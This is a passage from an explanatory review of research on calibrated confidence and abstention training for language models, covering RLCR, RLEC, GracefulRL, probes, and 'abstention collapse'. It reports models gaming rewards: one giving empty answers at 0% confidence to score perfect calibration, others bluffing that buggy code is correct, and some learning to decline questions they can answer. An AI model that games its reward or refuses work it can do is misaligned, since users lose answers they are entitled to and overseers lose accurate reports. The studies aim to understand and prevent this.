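The starting model matters too. On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error of OLMo 2 7B to 9 points, compared with 38 for RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, the error was still 23 points for RLCR, compared with 36 for RLVR.

### What each part of the training does

The last rows of the table show why the reward needs a term for correctness. When Damani and colleagues continued training the RLVR model with the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero, while its calibration was perfect. They prevented this by applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens. That model kept its accuracy, but its confidence was much worse than RLCR's at ranking answers.

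The model in the abstention row earned 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The researchers then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. The poor result shows that learning to decline at one threshold doesn't teach a model to give graded probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model would make worse decisions about when to decline. In Mohamadi and colleagues' direct comparison of decisions, the ternary reward did at least as well as stated confidence.

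Most of RLCR's benefit comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. On HotpotQA, RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for RLVR. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis cut its responses to 113 tokens and raised its calibration error from 3 points to 9. On the other tasks, skipping the analysis saved about 120 tokens per question and raised the error from 21 points to 26. Asking the RLVR model to write an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

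Stating a number therefore uses few tokens, while the analysis more than doubled the length of these short responses. For a model that already thinks for 10,000 tokens, an analysis of this length would add less than 2%.

### Applying a user's threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model that could serve users with different thresholds. They first stated a random threshold *t* in each training prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and it abstained too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

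The model then stated its confidence, and a rule withheld any answer whose confidence was below the user's threshold. Averaging the reward over evenly spread thresholds gives the same formula as RLCR.

The method can also flag individual steps in a solution. The model divides its final solution into steps and gives a confidence and a short reason for each. The interface highlights steps whose confidence is below the user's threshold rather than deleting them, because deleting a step could make the rest incoherent.

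Training a model to state its confidence in each step is harder because only the final answer is known to be right or wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore combined the step confidences into one number and applied the usual reward to it. If they multiplied the confidences, a wrong ten-step solution with 80% on every step would get 11% overall, which is reasonable for the whole solution even though 80% is far too high for the faulty step. Using the lowest step confidence instead gives the model a reason to assign 11% to the weakest step. When GPT-5 judged the individual steps, the ranking score was 0.79 with the minimum and 0.74 with the product, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

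### The accuracy-to-hallucination ratio

Wu and colleagues base their main results on what they call the signal-to-noise ratio, the share of questions a model answers correctly divided by the share it answers wrongly. They average each share over all thresholds from 0 to 1, then divide the ratio of these averages by the ratio when the model answers every question. The gain is the logarithm of the result.

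This has a simpler form. An answer with confidence *r* passes every threshold up to *r*, so it counts for a fraction *r* of the thresholds. The gain is therefore

ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

If right answers average 80% confidence and wrong answers average 40%, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. Halving every confidence score would leave the gain unchanged, so the gain measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not calibration.

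Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on math problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. The last column is accuracy minus the Brier score, which is the average reward under the RLCR formula.

| Model | Accuracy | Gain | Ranking | Calibration error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary RLVR | 36.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 56 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.23 |
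| Qwen3-4B, PPO's value network | 38.7% | 1.20 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 16 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 16 | 0.47 |

The small model was much better than GPT-5 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but GPT-5 earned twice the reward, averaged over thresholds, because it solved many more problems.

PPO's value network, which estimates the expected reward during training, also gave good confidence estimates. Its estimate at the last token requires no extra generated text, and on BeyondAIME it was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

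The stated confidence transferred better to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model had a calibration error of 46 points, compared with 67 for the value network and 82 for the original Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues describe this error as comparable to that of frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an error of 45 points. But the 4B model got only 6% of these questions right, so always stating 0% confidence would have given it an error of 6 points. Its ranking score, which rose from 0.56 to 0.70, is clearer evidence of transfer.

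### Stating a confidence or following a threshold

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, returned to the approach that had failed for Wu's group and trained a model to follow a confidence threshold in its prompt. They attribute the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. After this division, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Without the division, however, questions with high thresholds can dominate training because their penalties are large.

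Their method, RLEC, drops the division and multiplies all rewards for a question by (1 − *t*)<sup>*b*</sup>, where *b* rises from 0 to 1 during training. At a threshold of 90%, this shrinks the penalty for a wrong answer from 9 points to 0.9 and the reward for a right answer from 1 point to 0.1. The ratio between them stays the same, so the best decision doesn't change.

After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined about 19% of questions when the stated threshold was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% required by the highest threshold. The failure of earlier attempts therefore doesn't mean that one model can't learn to follow many thresholds.

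He and colleagues compared RLEC with an RLCR model, withholding that model's answers when its confidence fell below the threshold *t*. A right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong answer lost *t*. They averaged the score over thresholds from 0 to 90%.

| Model | Ordinary RLVR | RLCR with a cutoff | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Neither approach is clearly better. RLEC's lead with the larger model came mostly from factual questions, while RLCR did slightly better on four tests of math and science. With the smaller model, RLCR was also ahead on two of the three factual tests. RLEC's average shortfall from the requested accuracy was much smaller at 4B (0.013 compared with 0.090), but the difference may be partly an artifact. On four tests, RLCR's shortfall was exactly 0.090, the value the formula gives when a model has no right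 answers at the 90% threshold, so RLCR probably declined every question there.

The main practical advantage of a stated confidence is that one response can serve users with different thresholds, while RLEC requires running the model again for each threshold. However, RLEC allows finer control. He and colleagues could adjust its behavior in steps of one percentage point, while their RLCR model stated confidence only in tenths, so a cutoff of 83% had the same effect as one of 90%.

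Both methods need someone to choose the threshold. With RLCR, someone must also apply it, either in software or by reading the stated confidence and deciding what to do. A low confidence score is easier to overlook than an abstention, and a user who copies an invented name and ignores the "25%" beside it is no better off than with an ordinary model.

### Confidence that hardly varies

Training can lower a model's calibration error without making it better at recognizing its mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found this when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on math. Calibration error fell, but the ranking score didn't improve. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

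They trace the problem to how the model stated its confidence before training. Fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model generates, and the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that almost always writes "95%" therefore gets little feedback about "30%". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that stated confidence stays concentrated on a few values after RLCR training.

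Damani and colleagues found a wide spread of confidence values, but they started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Their weaker result with Qwen3-8B fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration as the weight on the Brier score changed, so increasing that weight isn't an easy solution.

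Wang and colleagues propose a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target across all responses is still 40%. They use equal numbers of responses for every target value so that the model practices stating low confidence as well as high. The model learns its reasoning only from the right responses. On 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

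### Do probes and repeated answers know more?

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained one to predict whether Qwen3-14B would answer trivia questions correctly, using the state just before the answer. The probe's calibration error was 1.5 points on trivia and between 1.4 and 7.8 points on three other factual tests. The calibration error of the model's stated confidence was 18 to 66 points on the same responses.

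That comparison used a model with no special training in stating confidence. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR had a lower calibration error than a probe on the RLVR model, at 3 points versus 10 on HotpotQA and 21 versus 38 on other tasks. The results may differ partly because the probes read different layers of the network. Damani's group used the final layer, while Xi and colleagues found that probes worked best about 60% to 65% of the way through and transferred less well near the output.

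A probe also requires access to the model's internal state, which users of a commercial model don't have. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the model to state the probe's estimate. They replaced the confidence in 10,000 of the model's own responses with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the pretrained version of the model on them. On new factual tests, its calibration error fell from 54 points to 11. When they instead used the model's actual success rate on each question as the label, the error was 23 points, even though those labels were more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model can more easily learn to report what its internal state already represents.

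Agreement among several answers to the same question is another estimate of a model's confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence in three reasoning models on 17 tasks. The table gives ranking scores.

| Source of confidence | Math | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
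| Stated, average of eight responses | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement among eight responses | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, two responses | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both, eight responses | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The two sources complement each other, since combining them over two responses worked better than using either alone over eight. But a second response doubles the thinking, and that takes far more compute than writing a number or a short analysis. These models also hadn't been trained with a confidence reward, so agreement might add less to a model that had.

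None of these methods reliably catches an error that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was 67%, and the other sources ranged from 65% to 89%. Sampling more answers wouldn't reveal such a mistake either, because the answers would agree.

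## Why can a penalty for errors silence a model on questions it can answer?

Chow's rule gives the policy with the highest expected score, but training a model on that score doesn't always produce that policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model with a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten steps, the model declined almost every question, including questions it got right about 95% of the time when it had to answer.

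### One decision for many questions

Suppose a correct answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when the model has more than an 82% chance of being right. The model has a 25% chance of being right on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. Answering a hard question loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, but answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question.

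Che and colleagues prove that training would bring the model close to Chow's rule if it could adjust its probability of answering separately for each question. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes it less likely to answer hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones, until it learns to treat them differently. The hard questions dominate the first updates, so the model starts to decline every question.

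In their analysis, abstention collapse requires three conditions:

1. Answering every question loses points on average.
2. The decision to answer depends on a signal that all questions share and that has a fixed range, such as a confidence score between 0 and 1. Once the model has a strong general tendency to decline, it must learn to give this signal a very large weight before an easy question can overcome that tendency.
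3. The model chooses between answering and abstaining during training, instead of always answering and leaving the choice until later.

Removing any one of these prevents the collapse in the class of models they analyze.

### Two forces that fade together

Once the model declines nearly everything, it rarely gets feedback on its answers, so training does little to make it answer easy questions again, even though doing so would earn points. Let *a* be its probability of answering a question and *q* the probability that the answer is right. The expected score is *a*[(1 + *L*)*q* − *L*]. Training changes the log-odds of answering, *v* = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and the score's slope with respect to *v* is *a*(1 − *a*)[(1 + *L*)*q* − *L*]. The factor *a*(1 − *a*) approaches zero as the model becomes certain to decline.

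Developers usually also penalize drift away from the original model, and they might expect this to stop the collapse. The usual penalty is *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Its slope contains the same factor. If *v*₀ is the original log-odds of answering, the two forces together are

*a*(1 − *a*)[(1 + *L*)*q* − *L* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

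The table shows this for an easy question from the example, with *β* = 0.01 and an original model that answers 88% of the time.

| Probability of answering | Push toward answering from the reward | Pull toward the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.065 | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.1% | 0.00072 | 0.00009 |

The KL penalty also has an upper limit. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the divergence for declining all of them is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At *β* = 0.01, the penalty deducts 0.02 points, while continuing to answer 88% of the questions in the example loses about 2.1 points. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for total abstention infinite, but that isn't the usual method. Che and colleagues show that an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, fades in the same way as the ordinary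 KL penalty.

A developer could easily miss the problem because the average reward, which is negative while the model answers everything, rises toward zero as the model stops answering. Under Che and colleagues' conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* units of training, which looks like steady improvement. The model slowly learns to distinguish the questions where answering earns a positive expected reward, so it isn't permanently stuck, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the weight it has to put on the shared signal.

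### How GRPO can erase the size of the penalty

Suppose a GRPO group contains 15 abstentions and one answer. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. On average, training therefore favors answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A developer who sets a 9-point penalty wants the model to answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, but in this group the threshold is 50%, the same as with a 1-point penalty.

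Che and colleagues show that the effect of this division, which He and colleagues dropped from their method, depends on how often the model answers. When groups contain many answers, training favors answering over abstaining once the chance of success passes roughly the intended threshold. When there is less than about one answer per group, that threshold moves to 50%. With a 9-point penalty, training therefore pushes the model to abstain on a question it has a 70% chance of getting right if answers are common, and to answer it if they are rare. If the model could treat that question separately, its answer rate on it would settle at a level that depends mainly on the group size.

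This was checked by training a decision rule with four parameters on top of a frozen language model. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not affect the direction or strength of the push.

Removing the division restores the penalty's size, but it doesn't remove the three conditions for collapse. Replacing groups whose responses all earn the same reward with newly sampled ones doesn't help either. Each update then has a stronger signal but requires more responses, and Che and colleagues prove that the expected push per response stays the same.

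### Testing whether the model still knows the answers

For their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. The model's initial success rate was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the training questions, and at least 90% on the rest. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could read its exact probability of answering. They used RLOO, which is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

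They tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

The model came to decline questions it could still answer, so damaged knowledge does not explain why it declined. The researchers showed this with a forced-answer test, in which they fixed the first token to the answering symbol and sampled 256 answers to each question. Between 94% and 97% of these answers were right throughout training. At the experiment's threshold of 82%, which corresponds to a 4.5-point penalty, each answer would have earned about 0.7 to 0.8 points on average.

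Control runs show that the hard questions caused the collapse. In these runs, Che and colleagues used the same random choices but removed the reward signal from the hard questions while keeping the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 in all three control runs. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

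The single run with the 7-billion-parameter version started more cautiously, with the model answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to decline. It still collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. By the end, the median was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions. Its control had reached a median of 0.93 within ten steps. None of the smaller models recovered in 8,000 steps.

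Grading errors don't explain the result. The researchers checked 3,600 grades by hand and found that their software had missed some right answers, mostly on hard questions. Correcting for this raised accuracy on the hard questions from 23% to 30–35%, still far below the threshold.

### Two ways to keep a training signal

Che and colleagues address this by making the model answer every training question and learn a separate confidence score. Developers apply the threshold for abstaining only when people use the model, so it keeps getting feedback on its answers throughout training.

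The reward resembles RLCR's, but Che and colleagues give correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, as in RLCR, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p*² if the model reports its confidence honestly. Raising *p* from 0 to 1% therefore gains only 0.0001 points, which gives the model almost no incentive to improve on very hard questions. With Che and colleagues' weight of 2 on correctness, the expected reward is *p* + *p*² plus a constant, and the same improvement gains 0.0101 points.

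| Model | Coverage at the 82% threshold | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, after | 78% to 81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B, after | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

The 1.5B results come from three runs and the 7B results from one. The smaller model's coverage is still well short of ideal. The 47% starting figure comes from questions the model got right more than 90% of the time, so the confidence score was rejecting many good answers. It still rejected some after training.

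The model also never wrote down its confidence, which a simple linear classifier read from the model's internal state after the question. Damani and colleagues have shown that a similar reward can train written confidence, but Che and colleagues haven't tested that version of their remedy. Written confidence can lose its training signal too. Wang and colleagues found that a model gets little feedback about confidence values it almost never writes. Kumaran found that stated confidence can follow a model's readiness to answer more closely than its accuracy.

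Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same kind of collapse but kept abstention as a choice during training. In one experiment, a small neural network could earn 1 point by solving a maze or 0.4 points by walking to a safe square, while hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. When trained with either GRPO or RLOO, the network soon went to the safe square every time. In further RLOO runs, the same thing happened at every safe reward tested from 0.3 upward, while at 0.1 the network almost stopped using the safe square.

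Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − *c*) ln(probability of success) + *c* ln(1 − probability of error),

where *c* is the value of the safe option. The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so its slope doesn't fade as the model stops answering.

This objective changes the best policy as well as the training signal. For a single question with a fixed chance *q* of success, the best policy is to always answer when *q* is at least *c*. Below that threshold, the model would always decline under Chow's rule, but under this policy it answers with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). At *c* = 0.8 and *q* = 25%, it would still answer 27% of the time.

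Arora and colleagues trained one model to answer at five levels of caution, described in words in the prompt. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting still reduced wrong answers from 79.1% under ordinary RLVR to 8.9%, while lowering right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. At both 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the model gave more right answers for a given error rate than an RLCR model with a confidence cutoff.

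GracefulRL still depends on the model answering occasionally. Developers estimate the two probabilities from a group of responses. If the model abstains in all of them, they all receive the same weight, and subtracting the average leaves no training signal.

### A sure payoff against a risky attempt

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gives a simple way to predict which runs will collapse. It compares an option that always earns a reward of *b* with an attempt that earns *r* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, their average reward is *pr*. GRPO without division by the standard deviation favors attempts when *pr* > *b*, and otherwise it favors the option with the certain reward.

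Abstention fits this form because adding *L* to every ternary reward leaves the advantages unchanged and makes abstention worth *L*, a right answer 1 + *L* and a wrong answer 0. Training then favors attempts when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). This is Chow's threshold, except that *p* is now the model's average success rate over the training questions. The comparison therefore predicts a collapse under Che and colleagues' first condition, which is that answering every question would lose points.

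In most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a bluff receives the guaranteed reward instead of an abstention. For example, a model might have to say whether a Python function is correct. Tests can confirm that the function fails on a given input, but they can't prove that it never fails. The model therefore receives *b* whenever it calls a function correct, and *r* if it calls the function buggy and supplies an input on which it fails. The bluff is to call a buggy function correct. Their main task has the same structure but uses logic puzzles, in which the model must say whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules.

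Across seven combinations of model and task, no run collapsed if *pr*/*b* started above 1. Some runs that started slightly below 1 also avoided collapse because *p* rose during training. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the guaranteed reward for abstaining makes attempts rarer while practice makes the remaining attempts more successful. The model recovers if *pr*/*b* passes 1 before the model stops attempting answers.

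They tested this explanation with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random. Its odds matched the model's initial success rate, so at the start the expected reward was the same as under the ordinary scheme, but better attempts earned nothing extra. The table shows how many runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on the easier logic puzzles ended with the model giving the honest verdict at least 60% of the time.

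| *pr*/*b* at the start | Reward for valid attempts | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

In the four successful runs at 0.95, the model's success rate rose from 77% to 86% or 87%, which brought *pr*/*b* to about 1.06. Most of this gain came from getting better at solving the puzzles. Attempts at the end of training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's, and only about 1 point of that came from choosing easier puzzles. But this improvement could rescue only runs that started close to the threshold, and at 0.93 two runs that differed only in their random seed ended differently.

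### Questions that pull on each other

Comparing *pr* with *b* leaves out the questions on which the bluff's verdict is true. Training a model to call correct programs correct also makes it more likely to call buggy ones correct. The same kind of interference makes Che and colleagues' model decline easy questions.

Because of it, a run that starts just above the threshold can get worse before it improves. At *pr*/*b* = 1.25, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified 66% of buggy programs at the start, none by step 30, and 39% by step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained it only on buggy programs, this dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

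Rewarding attempts more isn't always better either. After training at a ratio of 3, two coding models judged correct programs to be correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 2, the share hardly changed.

### Generous, then cut

If collapse depends on the model's current success rate, developers can start with a reward that favors attempts and make it stricter after the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov call this schedule "generous, then cut". Developers should switch once the trained model's success rate puts *pr*/*b* above 1 at the stricter reward.

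They tested it on harder logic puzzles, where the original model's success rate was 66%. Training with rewards only for valid proofs and refutations raised this to 77%. They then switched to a stricter reward, for which *pr*/*b* was 1.07 with the improved model but would have been 0.92 with the original. In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. When they used the stricter reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and had recovered only to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps.

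The comparison doesn't hold total training constant, since the improved model had 200 extra training steps before the switch. A lottery in the generous phase provides a partial check on the easier puzzles. The model trained with the lottery didn't improve its success rate, and its honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. With the ordinary reward, the model's honesty never fell below 89%.

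For abstention, the schedule would start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves. Gao and colleagues' KARL also postpones most of its abstention training, but it has no such criterion for when to change the reward.

### The grade-school math test

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer or decline grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The original model got 70.1% of its attempts right, so the predicted limit for the penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34 points. Before training, the model declined 2% of the problems. The table shows the results after 100 steps.

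| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering threshold | Runs | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | At least 99% |

The run with a penalty of 2.93 started slightly above the limit, but the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering, well short of the 90% needed.

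Under Chow's rule, whether the model answers a problem should depend on its chance of solving that problem. For these models, it depended mostly on their average accuracy instead. With the highest penalty, they declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. With the two lowest penalties, they answered most of the problems on which their success rate had been below the threshold. With a penalty of 2.93, they were slightly selective, declining 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the others.

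These results also suggest how much raising the penalty gradually could help. With the lowest penalty, the model almost never declined to answer and its accuracy rose to about 79%, which would raise the limit to about 3.8 points. That increase is useful, but a 9-point penalty would still be unsafe for this model. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test the schedule or run a lottery on abstention, so the evidence that improvement rescued the run at 2.93 is less direct than for the logic puzzles.

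### Why ternary rewards often work

Most of the earlier experiments with ternary rewards didn't end in total refusal. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL and TIAR use a penalty of 1 point, so an effective penalty of 1 is no different from the intended one. The answering threshold is also only 50%, and many training sets are easy enough that a model's average accuracy exceeds it. For example, the Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained with retrieved documents started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

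Average accuracy could also explain Jha and colleagues' results on medical questions. Granite declined most of the questions once the threshold exceeded its initial accuracy, while Qwen3, whose initial accuracy was above every threshold, never declined most of them.

But low average accuracy doesn't always lead to total refusal. Before training, Gao and colleagues' Llama answered 39% of its questions correctly and 55% wrongly, and their Qwen2.5 answered 23% correctly and 45% wrongly, so answering everything would have lost points for both. After training with the fixed ternary reward, both gave fewer right answers, but neither stopped answering altogether. A 4-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained with penalties as high as 9 points still answered about half the questions at the highest threshold. Their training prompts included thresholds from 0 to 90%, so answering had a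 positive expected reward in many of them, which may have prevented a collapse.

The length of training matters too. One of Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models declined nearly all the easy puzzles early in training but later recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest the race could explain this recovery, but they haven't tested that explanation on the model. So a developer can't tell from a collapse in coverage alone whether coverage will recover. A forced-answer test would at least show whether the model can still solve the problems it declines.

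The evidence for these mechanisms comes from small models and short tasks. Che and colleagues chose their training questions so that answering everything would lose points, and both of their language models were from the Qwen2.5 family. Bottman and Oblomkov's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of their results come from one or two runs.

Che and colleagues' models also had to choose whether to answer or decline with their first token, before doing any reasoning. A reasoning model can decide after thousands of tokens, when it may be much easier to tell whether it has solved the problem. That might let it learn to separate solved problems from unsolved ones before the penalty trains it to stop answering, but Che and colleagues didn't test this, or refusals in the model's own words.

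Larger models can still meet the first condition if the penalty is high enough. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Artificial Analysis factual test would have been 88% even if it had correctly answered every question it declined or only partly answered. That is below the 90% threshold for a 9-point penalty, so in training on similar questions with that penalty, always answering would score worse than always abstaining. It is unknown whether a model of that size would collapse into abstention.

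## Can a model learn to give up early?

Che and colleagues' models had to answer or decline with their first token. Davidov and colleagues analyzed a rule that lets a model abstain at any token.

### A decision at every token

In their setup, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns a fixed reward *A* between 0 and 1. This is the ternary reward on another scale, and *A* is Chow's threshold. An *A* of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer in the ternary reward.

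Let *v* be the probability that the chain will give the right answer if it runs to the end. The model abstains the first time *v* falls below *A*.

A probe estimates *v* from the model's internal state at each token. To train it, the researchers had the model write complete solutions, then labeled every token in a solution by whether the final answer was correct. If 30% of the solutions that pass through similar states end up correct, the probe does best by predicting 30%. The correctness of an intermediate answer would be a worse label, because the model may later abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one.

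The probe adds only about 10,000 parameters, so it takes little compute to run. Training it doesn't change the language model, so the model can't learn to abstain on every question. Anyone who finds the system too cautious can lower the threshold.

### How far the proofs reach

Davidov and colleagues prove that, if *v* is known exactly, the rule never has a lower expected score than always answering or always abstaining, because it intervenes only where continuing is worth less than *A*. Under the same assumption, it also does at least as well as applying the same threshold once, before the model starts to think.

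The guarantee is weaker when the rule is compared with a single check made later. Suppose *A* is 0.75, *v* is 60%, and the next block of thinking will move *v* to either 90% or 30%, with equal probability. The rule abstains immediately and earns 0.75. A system that waited for the block would continue at 90% and abstain at 30%, averaging 0.825. The theorem subtracts the difference, 0.075, from the guarantee. The paper calls this difference the recovery surplus. It equals the value of computation in the earlier example with the same probabilities, which was 0.3 points on a scale four times as large.

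The surplus is zero if a chain that falls below the threshold never recovers. That assumption is doubtful for reasoning models, which often backtrack and correct themselves.

Another theorem shows that the rule is the best possible policy if the underlying model is already the best possible at answering. The proof sets no limit on what that model can know or compute, so the model would correctly answer every question that has a right answer and would need to abstain only on the rest. The theorem therefore offers little guidance on when a fallible model should give up, and the researchers acknowledge that their test models don't meet its conditions.

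The rule also ignores any penalty for using tokens. Suppose *v* is 80%, but finishing will take another 20,000 tokens, and each thousand deducts 0.01 points. Continuing is then worth 0.6 points and abstaining 0.75, yet the rule continues because 80% is above the threshold. This error makes the model run too long, whereas ignoring the chance to abstain later makes it stop too soon. Davidov and colleagues suggest varying the abstention reward with the state of the chain, since a problem that the model has nearly solved may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

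### Results on math problems

They tested the rule on Phi-3 and on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in math. For comparison, they applied the same kind of probe only once, either before the solution began or after a fixed number of tokens. They also asked the models whether they could answer the question and fine-tuned them to predict whether they could.

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the rule gave Phi-3 a selective accuracy of 64% when it declined 90% of the problems, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Qwen solved 43% of the problems when it always answered. When it declined 90% of them, its selective accuracy was 91% with the rule, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

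Per thousand problems, Qwen gave 91 right answers and 9 wrong ones with the rule, and 75 right and 25 wrong with the alternative. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, the rule scores 10 and the alternative −150. But the rule makes Qwen decline so often that it loses most of the 430 right answers it could have given, so the rule beats answering everything only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points.

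Without abstaining, Phi-3 solved 87% of the GSM8K problems and Qwen solved 88%. When they declined 70% of the problems, their accuracy on the ones they answered was 97.5% and 99%. The best single check, after 20 tokens, gave only 87.1% and 88.5%. The rule often stopped about that early too, after 16 to 34 tokens on average when it declined 60% to 80% of the problems. The most informative moment apparently varies between solutions, so a check at a fixed token often misses it.

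Declining a problem before starting saves all the tokens its solution would have used. When both methods declined 10% of the problems, the rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as declining at the start. When both declined 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many. If the declined problems had solutions of average length, declining 10% at the start would save 10% of all tokens, and the rule would save about 6% to 9%.

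A probe trained on GSM8K worked nearly as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse, but the probe outperformed all the alternatives in both directions. This is encouraging, because someone could train the probe on easy problems and use it on hard ones. But both datasets contain only math problems, and neither model had been trained to think for thousands of tokens before answering.

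The researchers set the threshold to decline a chosen share of problems. On new problems from the same dataset, the share declined was within 1.2 percentage points of that target on average. Setting the threshold from the penalty for a wrong answer is harder because the probe's estimates weren't well calibrated.

### Noticing a gap and carrying on

All of those math problems had answers. A model can also stop because a problem lacks a necessary fact, and many models detect that it is missing long before they finish.

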